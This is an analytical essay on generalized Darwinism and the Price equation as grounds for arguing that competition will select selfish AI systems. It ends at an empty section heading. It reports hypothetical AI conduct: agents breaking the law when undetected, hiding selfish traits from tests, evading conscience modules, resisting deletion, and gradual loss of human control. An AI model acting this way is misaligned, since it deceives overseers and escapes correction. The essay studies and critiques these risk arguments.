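# Generalized Darwinism and cultural evolution as sources of AI risk arguments

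## Natural selection described without biology

Generalized Darwinism is the claim that variation, selection and inheritance explain change in any population of varied, replicating things, living or not. It has recently become a source of arguments about AI risk. Competing companies copy, modify and drop AI systems. The argument is that if this competition acts on AI systems as natural selection acts on organisms, systems that are good at spreading will become common, and some may spread in ways that harm people. The worry grows as AI systems do more to design their successors. Harris (2026) tries to model this process in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*.

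These arguments also draw on three other fields, which share a description of natural selection that doesn't mention genes, organisms or species. Cultural evolution theory studies how ideas, skills and customs pass between people and change on the way. The theory of group and multilevel selection covers populations in which competition occurs between groups as well as between their members. Evolutionary economics treats firms as a population in which some ways of doing business spread and others disappear. Specialists in each field have argued for decades about how much its theory explains.

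### Lewontin's conditions

Charles Darwin's theory was about organisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, Darwin held that organisms vary and pass on some of the variation to their descendants. In his account, the struggle for existence in effect selects the variations that help organisms survive and reproduce, much as breeders choose which animals will reproduce.

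In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three principles. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). A population that meets all three conditions undergoes natural selection in the minimal sense. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* interprets Darwin as generalizing about actual species and Lewontin as making a conditional claim, that if a population has these features, we should expect it to evolve. There is a separate dispute about whether the conditions explain anything by themselves.

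Lewontin deliberately left genes off his list of conditions for natural selection. A population that meets the conditions would evolve whether offspring resemble their parents because of Mendelian genes, other material in the cell or culture. The list doesn't include scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, natural selection still occurs as long as one strain divides faster than the other.

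Lewontin's best illustration involved no organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed an enzyme with the chemical building blocks of RNA, so that any RNA molecule added to the tube served as a template for copies of itself. Copying mistakes produced mutants. When the experimenters added a substance that slows RNA synthesis, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number, while a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the substance was present. Lewontin also reported a view of life's origin in which the first complex molecules formed without templates. These molecules varied but did not copy themselves, so there was no heredity and selection could not begin.

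The 1970 wording is flawed because it requires fitness to be heritable. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains the problem with a simple case. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and tall parents have tall children, but height makes no difference to reproduction in the children's generation. Average height still rises because height is heritable, even though fitness is not. Godfrey-Smith (2007) notes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that Lewontin's later versions require only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait concerned, and that most people now use this form.

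"Fitness" here means how much a variant contributes to the next generation, not its strength or merit. For AI, it means how widely people or other AI systems copy, use or build upon a system or design, so a bad system can be fit if it spreads. Counting offspring is not always enough to measure fitness, because the speed of reproduction also matters. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that each split into exactly two, one type after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves the same number of offspring, but the fast type multiplies by 2 each day and the slow type by about 1.41, so the fast type takes over. Similarly, an AI design whose successors appear every three months could spread faster than one that leaves more successors per release but releases once a year.

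Heredity, which writers on economics and culture often call retention, is the resemblance between a version and the earlier one it came from. This resemblance can be weak. Godfrey-Smith requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations.

The conditions also do not require variation to be random or selection to be natural rather than artificial, though people tend to associate both with Darwinism. Godfrey-Smith allows that selection can act on variants that already lean in a useful direction, though selection then explains less of the result. A dog breeder's kennel meets the conditions as well as a forest does. Blind selection, meaning selection that no foresighted agent directs, is therefore only one of the kinds they cover. Showing that AI systems vary, inherit and differ in fitness does not establish who, if anyone, is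 doing the selecting.

### Replicators and interactors

In biology, the thing that gets copied is usually different from the thing that lives or dies. The philosopher David Hull named the two roles in 1980. A replicator is the thing copied, such as a gene. An interactor is the thing whose success or failure determines how much copying happens, such as an organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as "an entity on which selection acts directly". The biologist Richard Dawkins called much the same role a "vehicle".

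With AI, the obvious candidates for what is copied and what customers select are a model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine its behavior) and the deployed system built around them. Customers judge the product by its price, interface and behavior, without dealing with the weights directly, and if they like it the company copies the weights onto more machines. In economics, the corresponding pair is a routine, meaning a firm's regular way of doing something, and the firm itself.

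The distinction is useful for keeping track of what spreads and why, but it should not be treated as an extra requirement for natural selection. Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution by natural selection does not need replicators, which Dawkins and Hull understood as things that pass on their structure largely intact. Populations of sexually reproducing animals evolve, for example, even though the animals do not copy themselves. Showing that nothing in culture or in AI gets copied as exactly as a gene does not show that selection is absent.

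### From Darwin to Dennett

Darwin himself applied natural selection outside biology. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he compared the formation of languages with that of species and wrote that the survival of favoured words in the struggle for existence is natural selection.

In 1863, Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, applied natural selection to machines in a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, signed "Cellarius". The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, contains much of the present debate about AI risk. Butler treated the watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and suggested that clocks might one day go extinct. He argued that usefulness to people had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals.

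In his 1863 letter, Butler argued both ways about whether people or machines would end up in charge. He wrote that machines depended entirely on people for their reproduction and always would. A few lines later he allowed that machines might develop their own reproductive organs, because this would serve human interests. He also wrote that people were becoming more subservient to machines every day, as more of them spent their lives tending and improving machines. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, but the letter contains both the idea that human control of reproduction keeps machines tame and the idea that people will give up that control for their own convenience.

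In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell gave a more systematic version, describing creative thought as blind variation and selective retention. People try out ideas without knowing beforehand which will work, discard most of them and keep the ones that fit. "Blind" describes only the variation, so somebody with foresight could still do the selecting. Campbell claimed that this process lies behind every genuine gain in knowledge. Gary Cziko, a follower of Campbell's, conceded in *Without Miracles: Universal Selection Theory* (1995) that the claim can be stated so that it is true by definition, but he thought it could also be stated so that evidence might refute it. Campbell kept to the general view until his death in 1996. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), which his co-author finished, holds that wherever a system fits some criterion, a process of variation and selection is in general the best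 explanation.

In the best-known extension, Dawkins (1976) proposed in *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, that genes matter in evolution because they are replicators, and that human culture contains another sort of replicator, which he called memes. A meme is a unit of cultural transmission, or of imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase, a fashion in clothes or a way of making pots. It spreads when one person copies it from another. Dawkins also gave a non-human example, the songs of the saddleback, a New Zealand bird. Young males learned songs from their neighbours rather than their fathers, and occasionally a copying mistake produced a new song, which other birds then learned accurately.

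Dawkins thought that memes compete mainly for human attention, and that the successful ones last, get copied often and get copied accurately. He admitted to being on "shaky ground" about accuracy, since a scientist who passes on a colleague's idea nearly always changes it. He called genes and memes selfish only as a figure of speech, meaning that the variants we see are those that happened to get copied. The chapter's bolder claim is that a new replicator, once it appears, will tend to take over and start its own evolution, which need not serve the old one. Dawkins was thinking of ideas that spread without helping anybody's genes. Many writers on AI have applied the same claim, with little change, to software that spreads without helping anybody.

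In his 1983 essay "Universal Darwinism", Dawkins argued that only Darwinian selection could, even in principle, explain complex adaptation. He still defended a form of this claim in 2015, conjecturing in Edge's *This Is My Vision Of "Life"* that life anywhere in the universe would be Darwinian. The speaker in the Cambridge Philosophical Society's *Universal Darwinism*, a lecture given nearly forty years after the essay, accepted the central claims only in a hedged or loose form. The speaker agreed that adaptation always needs some interplay of variation and selection at some point in a system's history, but said that a neural network that adjusts its own connections becomes adapted in a different way from a lineage that reproduces.

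The philosopher Daniel Dennett completed the abstraction in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) by calling natural selection an algorithm, a procedure that works in any material and whose steps are so simple that they take no intelligence to carry out. One of his comparisons was a coin-tossing knockout tournament. With 1,024 players, someone is certain to win ten tosses in a row, but the winner need not be good at anything. In Dennett's account, evolution was never a procedure *for* producing any particular result, human beings included.

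Neighbouring fields drew on different parts of this tradition. Cultural evolution theorists started from the point that heredity need not be genetic, and built models in which people inherit through two interacting channels, genes and culture. Multilevel selection theorists replaced "individual" in Lewontin's conditions with "group", although Lewontin complained in 1970 that there was a great deal of theory about selection above and below the individual and almost no direct evidence. Evolutionary economists treated firms and routines as the population of varying, inheriting entities. For instance, *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) starts from George Price's technical definition of selection.

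### The Price equation

The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average into the part that occurs because some variants leave more descendants than others and the part that occurs because descendants differ from their parents. The version here follows Frank (2012), *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*.

Take a population at two moments and sort the earlier members into types, numbered $i$. Let $q_i$ be the share of the earlier population that belongs to type $i$, $w_i$ its fitness (the average number of descendants per member) and $z_i$ its value for some trait. Average fitness is $\bar{w} = \sum q_i w_i$. The share of the later population that descends from type $i$ is then

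$$q_i' = \frac{q_i w_i}{\bar{w}}$$

This is a share by ancestry. If a short parent has a tall child, the child counts here under "short". Now let $z_i'$ be the average trait value among the descendants of type $i$, and $\Delta z_i = z_i' - z_i$ the amount by which they differ from their ancestors. The change in the population's average is the later average minus the earlier one:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \sum q_i' z_i' - \sum q_i z_i$$

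Write $z_i + \Delta z_i$ in place of $z_i'$ and collect the terms:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \sum (q_i' - q_i)\, z_i + \sum q_i'\, \Delta z_i$$

In statistical notation the same thing reads

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The selection term, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)/\bar{w}$, is positive when members with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants, and negative when they tend to leave fewer. The transmission term, $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)/\bar{w}$, is the average difference between ancestors and their descendants, weighted by how many descendants each ancestor has. Frank warns against reading "transmission" narrowly, since the term includes everything that the selection term leaves out, such as mutation, learning, a change in the food supply, or a stroke of lightning.

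Deriving the Price equation requires no assumptions about nature. The equation is an identity, true of any two populations whose members can be linked by ancestry, so some critics call it empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues likened it to the footballer's advice that to win you should score more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that this is exactly what someone who does not know the rules needs to hear. The equation is a general definition of selection, and predictions have to come from a model of the particular case. Frank, who called the equation a mathematical tautology in 1995, defends it similarly. He argues that much of mathematics consists of rewriting quantities in equivalent forms, and that the test is whether the new form makes something easier to see.

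Suppose that companies have deployed 100 AI systems, of which 40 cut corners, say by skipping a check to finish a task sooner. Corner-cutters look faster, so companies build on them more, giving them a fitness of 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the other 60. If the trait is scored as 1 for corner-cutters and 0 for the rest, its average is the share of corner-cutters.

| | Cut corners | Do not | Corner-cutting share |
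|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Descendants, all like their parents | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Descendants, after developers correct 30% of those from corner-cutting parents | 42 | 78 | 35% |

Average fitness is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.2. The covariance is the average of fitness times trait, 0.60, minus the product of the two averages, 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48, which leaves 0.12. Dividing by 1.2 gives a selection term of +0.10. If every descendant resembles its parent, selection accounts for all of the change, and the share of corner-cutters rises from 40% to 50%.

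If developers find and correct the fault in 30% of the corner-cutters' descendants, $\Delta z$ for that type is −0.3, and the transmission term is 0.4 × 1.5 × (−0.3) / 1.2 = −0.15. The two terms add up to −0.05, so the corner-cutters' share falls from 40% to 35%, even though they still leave 1.5 times as many descendants as their rivals. With these figures, the break-even correction rate is 20%, at which selection adds ten percentage points to the share and correction removes them.

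Godfrey-Smith discusses an example of that balanced case, due to Robert Brandon, in which the trait is wealth. Richer individuals have more children, and their children are richer than other children, but children in general tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. In the worked version, all of Lewontin's conditions hold and parents' wealth correlates strongly with their children's, yet the distribution of wealth in the population does not change. The conditions guarantee selection pressure but not change, so showing that AI systems meet them is not enough to show that any trait will become more common.

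Predicting change over many generations requires assumptions beyond the Price equation, which, as Frank stresses, describes one step and contains no rule for the next. If the fitness values and the 30% correction rate stay fixed, the corner-cutting share keeps falling after the first step but levels off at 10%, because each corner-cutter still leaves 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 uncorrected descendants, which is more than one. To eliminate the trait, developers would have to correct more than a third of corner-cutters' descendants in every generation. The assumptions of fixed fitness values and a fixed correction rate could easily fail, because corner-cutters that are hard to detect would escape correction more often, and the correction rate would drift down.

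The outcome also depends on what developers do with faulty systems. Suppose they withdraw the 18 faulty descendants instead of repairing them. This lowers the fitness of corner-cutters from 1.5 to 1.05, so the change enters through the selection term. The remaining population has 42 corner-cutters out of 102, or about 41%, slightly more than at the start. Repair left a smaller share of corner-cutters here because each repaired system also added to the number of systems that do not cut corners.

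The trait in the equation can be fitness itself, and then the selection term becomes the variance of fitness divided by its average. Because a variance cannot be negative, average fitness can never fall if descendants exactly resemble their parents. This result goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher in 1930. In the example, average fitness rises from 1.2 to 1.25, but with the 30% correction it falls to 1.175. Harris makes the same general point about AI systems that design their own successors. A designed successor may differ greatly from its parent, so the transmission term can be large, and without further assumptions there is no reason to expect average fitness to rise. The popular view that evolution always produces better and better competitors holds only where heredity is close to perfect.

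The selection term measures association, not causation. Godfrey-Smith describes a trait that has no effect on reproduction but happens to occur in the same individuals as one that does. Both become more common, but only the useful trait has evolved by natural selection. He therefore adds a requirement that no version of the equation contains, which is that differences in the trait must partly cause the differences in fitness. Suppose that the corner-cutting systems in the example are also the cheapest, and that customers choose them for the price. The selection term is still +0.10, but the corner-cutters lose their advantage if a rival offers a careful system at the same price.

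## The argument that competition will select selfish AI systems

Lewontin's conditions do not specify which traits will spread. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, bases a prediction on two premises: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and it tends to produce selfish behavior. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. It would not help much if some developers built AIs that put people first, because others would build less scrupulous ones that spread faster.

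The argument does not depend on how future AI works. Similarly, people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity, and biologists had the theory of natural selection long before they knew about DNA. Hendrycks contrasts his argument with earlier accounts of AI risk, in which a flaw in training gives one very powerful system a bad goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. He thinks these accounts rely on fragile mechanisms, and that an AI obsessed with paperclips would compete poorly against AIs without that obsession. In his account, many AIs compete, none of them needs to want power, and people lose control gradually, as when an invasive species displaces native ones.

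### Why selection might dominate

The scenario begins with companies giving AI agents ordinary business goals, such as "plan a new marketing campaign". At first employees check the work, but after months without a mistake the companies drop the checks to save money. They then give the agents vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose to competitors that do. Eventually AIs run the projects that develop new AIs, and people have less say in what the next generation is like.

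Hendrycks then considers each of Lewontin's conditions. He expects variation because AI has improved gradually, with many useful systems in use at once, and because armies, companies and private users want different things. Groups of varied models also tend to be more accurate than single models. He describes one way to avoid variation, which he thinks is highly improbable. A fictional lab called OpenMind finds the recipe for human-level AI first and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to build a rival, so its well-meaning researchers shape nearly every AI in the world.

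He counts any resemblance between one version and the next as retention, and the Price equation requires no more than that. The resemblance can arise when a developer adapts an old model, one AI imitates another, or an AI produces training data for its successor. Even a company that trains a model from scratch reuses the architectures and datasets that worked before. Retention doesn't require reproduction, since a student who learns an idea from a teacher also retains some of it.

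Hendrycks argues that retention is compatible with rapid progress because each version only has to resemble the one before it. If many versions appear in a year, these small changes can add up until the population is unrecognizable, so a model may have little in common with the models of a few years earlier. He considers this fast evolution.

This works as a defence of the minimal condition. However, the appendix also gives stricter conditions, taken from Godfrey-Smith, under which the variation must persist "without developmental bias", meaning that descendants must not differ from their parents in a consistent direction. Developers who fix faults between versions introduce this bias, and in the corner-cutting example above, a 30% correction rate was enough to reverse the effect of selection. Hendrycks presents the strict conditions as sufficient but not necessary, so selection can still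 occur when they fail. However, a slight resemblance between versions then no longer shows which way the population will move.

Differences in fitness are the easiest condition to meet, because people already copy and use some AIs more than others. The argument depends on which traits cause these differences. An AI spreads if it is useful, but also if it only seems useful. People who rate a model's answers reward what they believe to be true, so a model that repeats their mistakes can score better than one that corrects them. Being hard to switch off also helps an AI persist. If a company has built its daily operations around one AI but can easily remove another, it is more likely to keep the first when it makes cuts.

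Hendrycks accepts that the conditions do not determine how strong selection will be. He says it will be strong if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different kinds of AI, and if companies or countries compete hard. Anyone who considers natural selection negligible would have to argue that adaptation will be slow, variety small and competition mild. This leaves out the possibility that selection will be strong but reward traits people want.

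His longest example of evolution outside biology allows for that possibility. Early web browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator displayed simple pages. Later browsers added video, tabs and pop-up blockers, and users switched to the ones they liked. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer an advantage by preventing users from removing it, but the browser became slow and insecure, many sites stopped working in it, and people left. Microsoft ended support for Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. The example shows variation, retention and differences in fitness without reproduction, as well as a rival copying the winner. But users did the selecting, and they mostly got better browsers. Microsoft's attempt to make its browser impossible to remove best fits the worry about AI, but it eventually failed.

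The paper's evidence that competition is already eroding safety comes from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built two decades later, learned chess by playing against itself. Language models then learned skills their makers had not planned, including explaining how to make bombs. At each step, according to Hendrycks, developers gave up some transparency and control to get better performance. This is true, but developers chose deep learning because it worked, and opacity came with it, much as the corner-cutting systems in the earlier example might sell because they are cheap. The history therefore does not show that competition rewards opacity, and a transparent method that performed as well could reverse the trend.

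### Natural and artificial selection

One could object that people choose which AIs to build and keep, so the selection is artificial, as in dog breeding. Hendrycks answers in the appendix that artificial selection does not easily overcome natural selection, and that the distinction is not useful here.

Some of his reasons concern how hard it is to select for good behavior. Training can reward an AI for exploiting loopholes, and an AI that recognizes a test can hide the traits its developers are trying to remove. Other reasons concern competition. A developer who removes selfish traits may end up with a weaker product and lose customers to a rival who keeps them. Once people depend on an AI, they may find it as hard to withdraw as the internet, which nobody can now shut down and rebuild more securely. Finally, the people supposedly in charge have little freedom, because they have to pick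 whatever keeps them competitive. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

He also quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. That remark carries little weight here because it is about what counts as selection, and animals that are both products of selection, such as wolves and sheepdogs, can still treat a lamb differently. The points about competition are stronger, but they are empirical claims about how little freedom developers and customers have. Critics who think everything depends on who controls AI reproduction reject them.

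Dropping the distinction also weakens the argument. If every commercial choice counts as natural selection, it is easy to show that natural selection dominates AI development. But the evidence that natural selection produces selfishness comes from wild animals, and it is less clear that this evidence applies to products that people choose.

### Why selection might favour selfishness

"Selfish" here describes behavior, whether or not it is intended. A selfish organism or AI increases the spread of its own information, often at the expense of others, and it can do so without bearing them any ill will. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, and infanticide accounts for an estimated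 quarter of cub deaths.

In the same sense, an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, even if it has no idea what a person is. The same is true of a charming AI companion whose users protest proposals to delete it, or an AI that helps engineers build more capable successors that are harder to understand. Hendrycks also calls AIs selfish, for simplicity, if they help one another but not people. He compares them to a worker bee that dies defending the hive. The bee's relatives carry much of the same genetic information, so its sacrifice benefits that information.

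This definition is broad enough to include a power loom that put weavers out of work. The most influential AIs could therefore be selfish in this sense without causing anything worse than ordinary technological unemployment. To conclude that selfish AIs would cause a catastrophe, Hendrycks also argues that AIs will become much more intelligent than people, and that people could not contain a selfish agent that anticipates their plans. Most of his case for danger depends on this further claim about capability, which does not follow from Lewontin's conditions.

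The most direct argument for selfishness concerns side-constraints, the limits a user sets on how an agent may pursue its goal. For example, one company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when it won't be detected. It may obey the law nearly all the time, but it does better than its rival when an undetectable crime would help it reach its goal.

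The argument works if the agent can judge its chances of being caught. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns $100,000 and carries a fine of $500,000. Taking it pays on average if the chance of detection is below 20%. An agent that estimates the chance at 10% when it is really 30% loses an average of $50,000 each time, and the company with the law-abiding agent does better. Hendrycks allows for fines in his wording of the weaker constraint, but much depends on enforcement and on the agent's judgement. The law-abiding company would gain a further advantage if customers avoided dishonest suppliers. Researchers have begun to test how often harmful traits win in practice.

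Selfish traits may also survive attempts to remove them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm observed that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people mostly restrain themselves when they would be caught. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to emit less during official tests than on the road. Hendrycks expects AIs that can tell a test from real use to get past developers in the same way, so screening would leave the AIs that are best at hiding their selfishness.

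Hendrycks argues that none of the main mechanisms that lead animals to help each other will protect people. Reciprocity works only while both sides have something to offer. He concedes that it might work with AIs about as capable as humans, but he thinks far more capable AIs would have as little reason to trade with people as people have to trade with ravens. Kin selection favours helping relatives, because they are likely to carry the same genes, but an AI's closest relatives are other AIs. Under the usual rule, which comes from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, helping spreads when relatedness multiplied by the benefit exceeds the cost. (The paper has the inequality the wrong way round, but this does not affect the argument.)

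Competition between groups can make members generous to each other, but chimpanzees that cooperate within a troop attack other troops. Hendrycks adds that a group of AIs and people would lose to a group of AIs alone unless the people contributed something. He is also unwilling to rely on moral progress to make intelligent AIs safe. That would require that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that the AIs act on them. A utilitarian AI might conclude that replacing people with happier machines would create more pleasure.

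These arguments are most convincing for a future in which AIs deal mainly with one another and no longer need people. As long as people pay for AIs and own the computers they run on, being useful to people is one of the best ways for an AI to spread. The argument therefore relies on its first part, which is that competitive pressure will lead people to gradually hand decisions over to AIs until AIs no longer depend on them.

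In the most extreme scenario, Hendrycks imagines AIs that can edit their own values. AIs that came to value their own spread above everything else would displace the rest, and beauty, pleasure and friendship would disappear from the population's values unless they helped AIs spread.

### The proposed remedies

Hendrycks thinks no single measure will be enough and recommends combining several, each of which may cover gaps in the others.

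| Remedy | How it would work | Weakness that Hendrycks concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Better training objectives | Developers reward good behavior. A "moral parliament" could simulate delegates for several moral theories, who bargain over what the AI should do. | AIs exploit loopholes, and may behave well only during tests. |
| Artificial conscience | A separate module blocks immoral actions before the AI takes them. | Evolutionary pressure may find a way around it. |
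| Honesty and inspection | Researchers, or other AIs, examine a network's internals for deception and dangerous plans. | An AI may sincerely believe a dangerous plan is safe, and networks may be too complex to understand. |
| An AI "Leviathan" | Many AIs band together, with human help, to stop any one AI from seizing power. | It fails if one AI is stronger than the rest combined, and its members could turn on people. |
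| Regulation and treaties | Governments approve AIs before release, as they do aircraft, and agree on international limits. | Competition within and between countries works against safety rules. |

He concludes with three practical recommendations. Governments and companies should support safety research. Nobody should give AIs rights for the next several decades, or build AIs that can suffer, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which AIs spread. Companies and countries should cooperate on an unprecedented scale "to extinguish competitive pressures".

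The proposals depend on more human control than the appendix allows. If a regulator can keep a dangerous AI off the market, or if withholding rights preserves people's influence over which AIs spread, then it matters who does the selecting, and the distinction between natural and artificial selection is useful after all. Hendrycks could answer that people have this control now and will lose it if they wait, but that is a weaker claim than saying that competition already determines most of the choices.

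### Where the premises come from

The argument that selection applies to AI takes its conditions for selection from Lewontin's 1970 paper and relies on George Price's *Selection and Covariance* (1970) for the claim that those conditions aren't specific to biology. Hendrycks says that the Price equation "formally" justifies each condition. But the equation is an identity, so it can describe selection among AIs without giving any reason to expect a particular result.

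Hendrycks cites Dennett on the wider use of Darwinism, Campbell and the psychologist Susan Blackmore's *The Meme Machine* (1999) on ideas, and Agner Fog, Richard Nelson and Alex Mesoudi on culture. On economics, he cites *Economics and Evolution* (1993) by Geoffrey Hodgson, who later co-wrote the work on social selection discussed above. He uses these works mainly to show that people have applied Darwinism in many fields. Not all of them show that it worked there, and many of the disputes in those fields bear directly on AI.

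The paper describes alchemy as a set of ideas that teachers passed on until some of them turned into chemistry. Cultural evolution theorists disagree about whether people copy ideas or rebuild them each time in a form that suits them. If people rebuild them, the spread of an idea depends less on selection. Campbell's theory was about blind variation, while AI developers vary their designs on purpose. Economists disagree about how reliably markets eliminate bad firms, and about whether it is firms or their routines that evolve. The paper does not discuss any of this, or the complaint that generalized Darwinism only redescribes what historians and economists already know.

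Hendrycks bases his argument for a tendency towards selfishness mostly on Dawkins, who wrote that universal love and the welfare of the species "simply do not make evolutionary sense". Hendrycks supports this with John Maynard Smith's game theory, in which a population of pure altruists is unstable because a selfish newcomer can exploit it. His list of ways cooperation can evolve draws on the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak. He treats kin selection and group selection as two separate mechanisms and does not discuss the long dispute over whether they are rival explanations or two descriptions of one process.

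### Later versions

In May 2023, Hendrycks brought the argument to a larger audience in a TIME article, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*. It tells the story of a chief executive whose AI assistant starts by drafting emails and ends up running the company. The article states the third condition as "the fittest variants propagate more successfully", which is true by definition if fitness means success in propagating. The longer paper avoids this by requiring only that different variants spread at different rates.

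*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, includes a shorter version of the argument in its chapter on the AI race. It follows sections on military and corporate competition and serves as a general description of both. They argue that people have only nominal influence over which AIs get selected. They cite OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and added a capped-profit structure in 2019 to raise money, and Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety and later decided they had to sell products too.

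Hendrycks presents the fullest version of the argument in his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (first edition, 2025), where he writes out the Price equation and calls Lewontin's conditions necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection. He also gives a better account of what pushes developers to neglect safety. In this account, selection can affect researchers at a cautious company even if it stays in business, because they foresee that they might lose and change their behavior in advance. He acknowledges that this process is "not based on actual selection events". The account is plausible for the AI industry, but it describes people planning ahead, and a biologist's model of selection would have to change a good deal to include that.

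The biggest change is an "information's eye view", an extension of Dawkins's view that selection ultimately favours genes rather than organisms. The two can conflict. Only mothers pass on mitochondrial DNA, so a mitochondrial variant that leads to more daughters can spread even if it harms the organisms that carry it. Hendrycks suggests that something similar could happen when an AI gives parts of its task to other AIs, which then pursue their own aims. He also counts the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 as a conflict of this kind. That comparison is loose, since the board and Altman disagreed about how to run a company and nothing was competing to be copied.

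The information's eye view makes the claim that selection produces selfishness safer but less informative. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a page on the textbook's website, gives information as the level of selection relevant to AI and says that altruism between relatives has no counterpart at that level. But information that spreads is selfish in this sense regardless of its effect on others. Dawkins's selfish genes also build worker bees that die for the hive. An AI design could spread because it serves people faithfully, and its information would still count as selfish. To predict harm, one has to show that harming people helps a design spread, which the side-constraint argument is meant to show.

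The textbook illustrates the instability of altruism with an imaginary population of foxes that share their food. In a hard season, one fox steals from the common store for her cubs. More of her cubs survive, some inherit her habits, and after enough hard seasons most foxes are thieves. In good seasons, theft brings little advantage, and the other foxes may punish it. Hendrycks concludes that selfishness grows with the intensity of selection. To limit it in AI, he suggests that people could reduce the competitive pressure on developers or change what makes an AI fit, by selecting against the most harmful AIs and for those that faithfully help people. The second approach amounts to artificial selection, which the 2023 appendix had treated as a weak defence. The website's summary of the chapter, *Collective Action Problems*, is also more cautious than the original paper, saying only that generalized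 Darwinism "may also provide a useful lens".

### Related arguments

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar danger nearly twenty years earlier in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines people who have copied their minds onto computers. To stay competitive, they hand over arithmetic to specialized software, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. The result could be a rich and complex economy with no conscious beings left to benefit from it. In a milder scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only drudgery. Humor, play and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but nothing guarantees that they will help in future. They might survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail, but an auditor could verify a worker's abilities more efficiently.

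Bostrom says he is not predicting these outcomes. He wants to undermine the assumption that evolution will keep producing things people value, and he sees no strong reason to believe either that future conditions will favour these outcomes or that they won't. If they do, he thinks the only way to avoid them is a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top that can control evolution. Hendrycks goes further and calls selfish AI the likely outcome. Since Bostrom's scenarios also involve variation, inheritance and competition, Hendrycks's extra confidence has to come from his claims about side-constraints and the failure of altruism.

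In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) reaches a similar conclusion with less biology. He describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they all value. Once one does so, the others have to follow or lose, and everyone ends up without it and no further ahead. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination limit these traps, but Alexander expects technology to weaken all three. The argument does not need heredity, because competitors can copy the winning move, so doubts about how faithfully AIs inherit traits do not weaken it. It does depend on how selfish the competitors are. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that the outlook would change if they were only 95% selfish.

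In *The Darwinian Trap* (2024), the Swedish entrepreneur Kristian Rönn combines the two approaches. He calls selection pressures that reward short-sighted behavior with bad consequences for everyone "Darwinian demons". For example, fishing crews that respect a quota lose out to crews that ignore it, until the fish are gone, as happened to the cod of the Grand Banks off Newfoundland. Rönn argues that a technical method for making AI safe will likewise achieve little if companies gain by not using it. He compares this to a survey in which most people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians, but were much less willing to buy one. Instead of Bostrom's singleton, Rönn wants decentralized global governance, in which companies that depend on each other through supply chains use trade and reputation to make cooperation profitable.

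## The argument that everything turns on who controls AI reproduction

Hendrycks thinks it makes little difference whether the selection of AIs is natural or artificial. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich disagree. They think that what an evolving population turns into depends almost entirely on who decides which of its members reproduce, and that people still make that decision for AI. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw much the same distinction, but think people could soon lose control. The two groups debated this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in July 2026.

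### How Darwinian is AI evolution?

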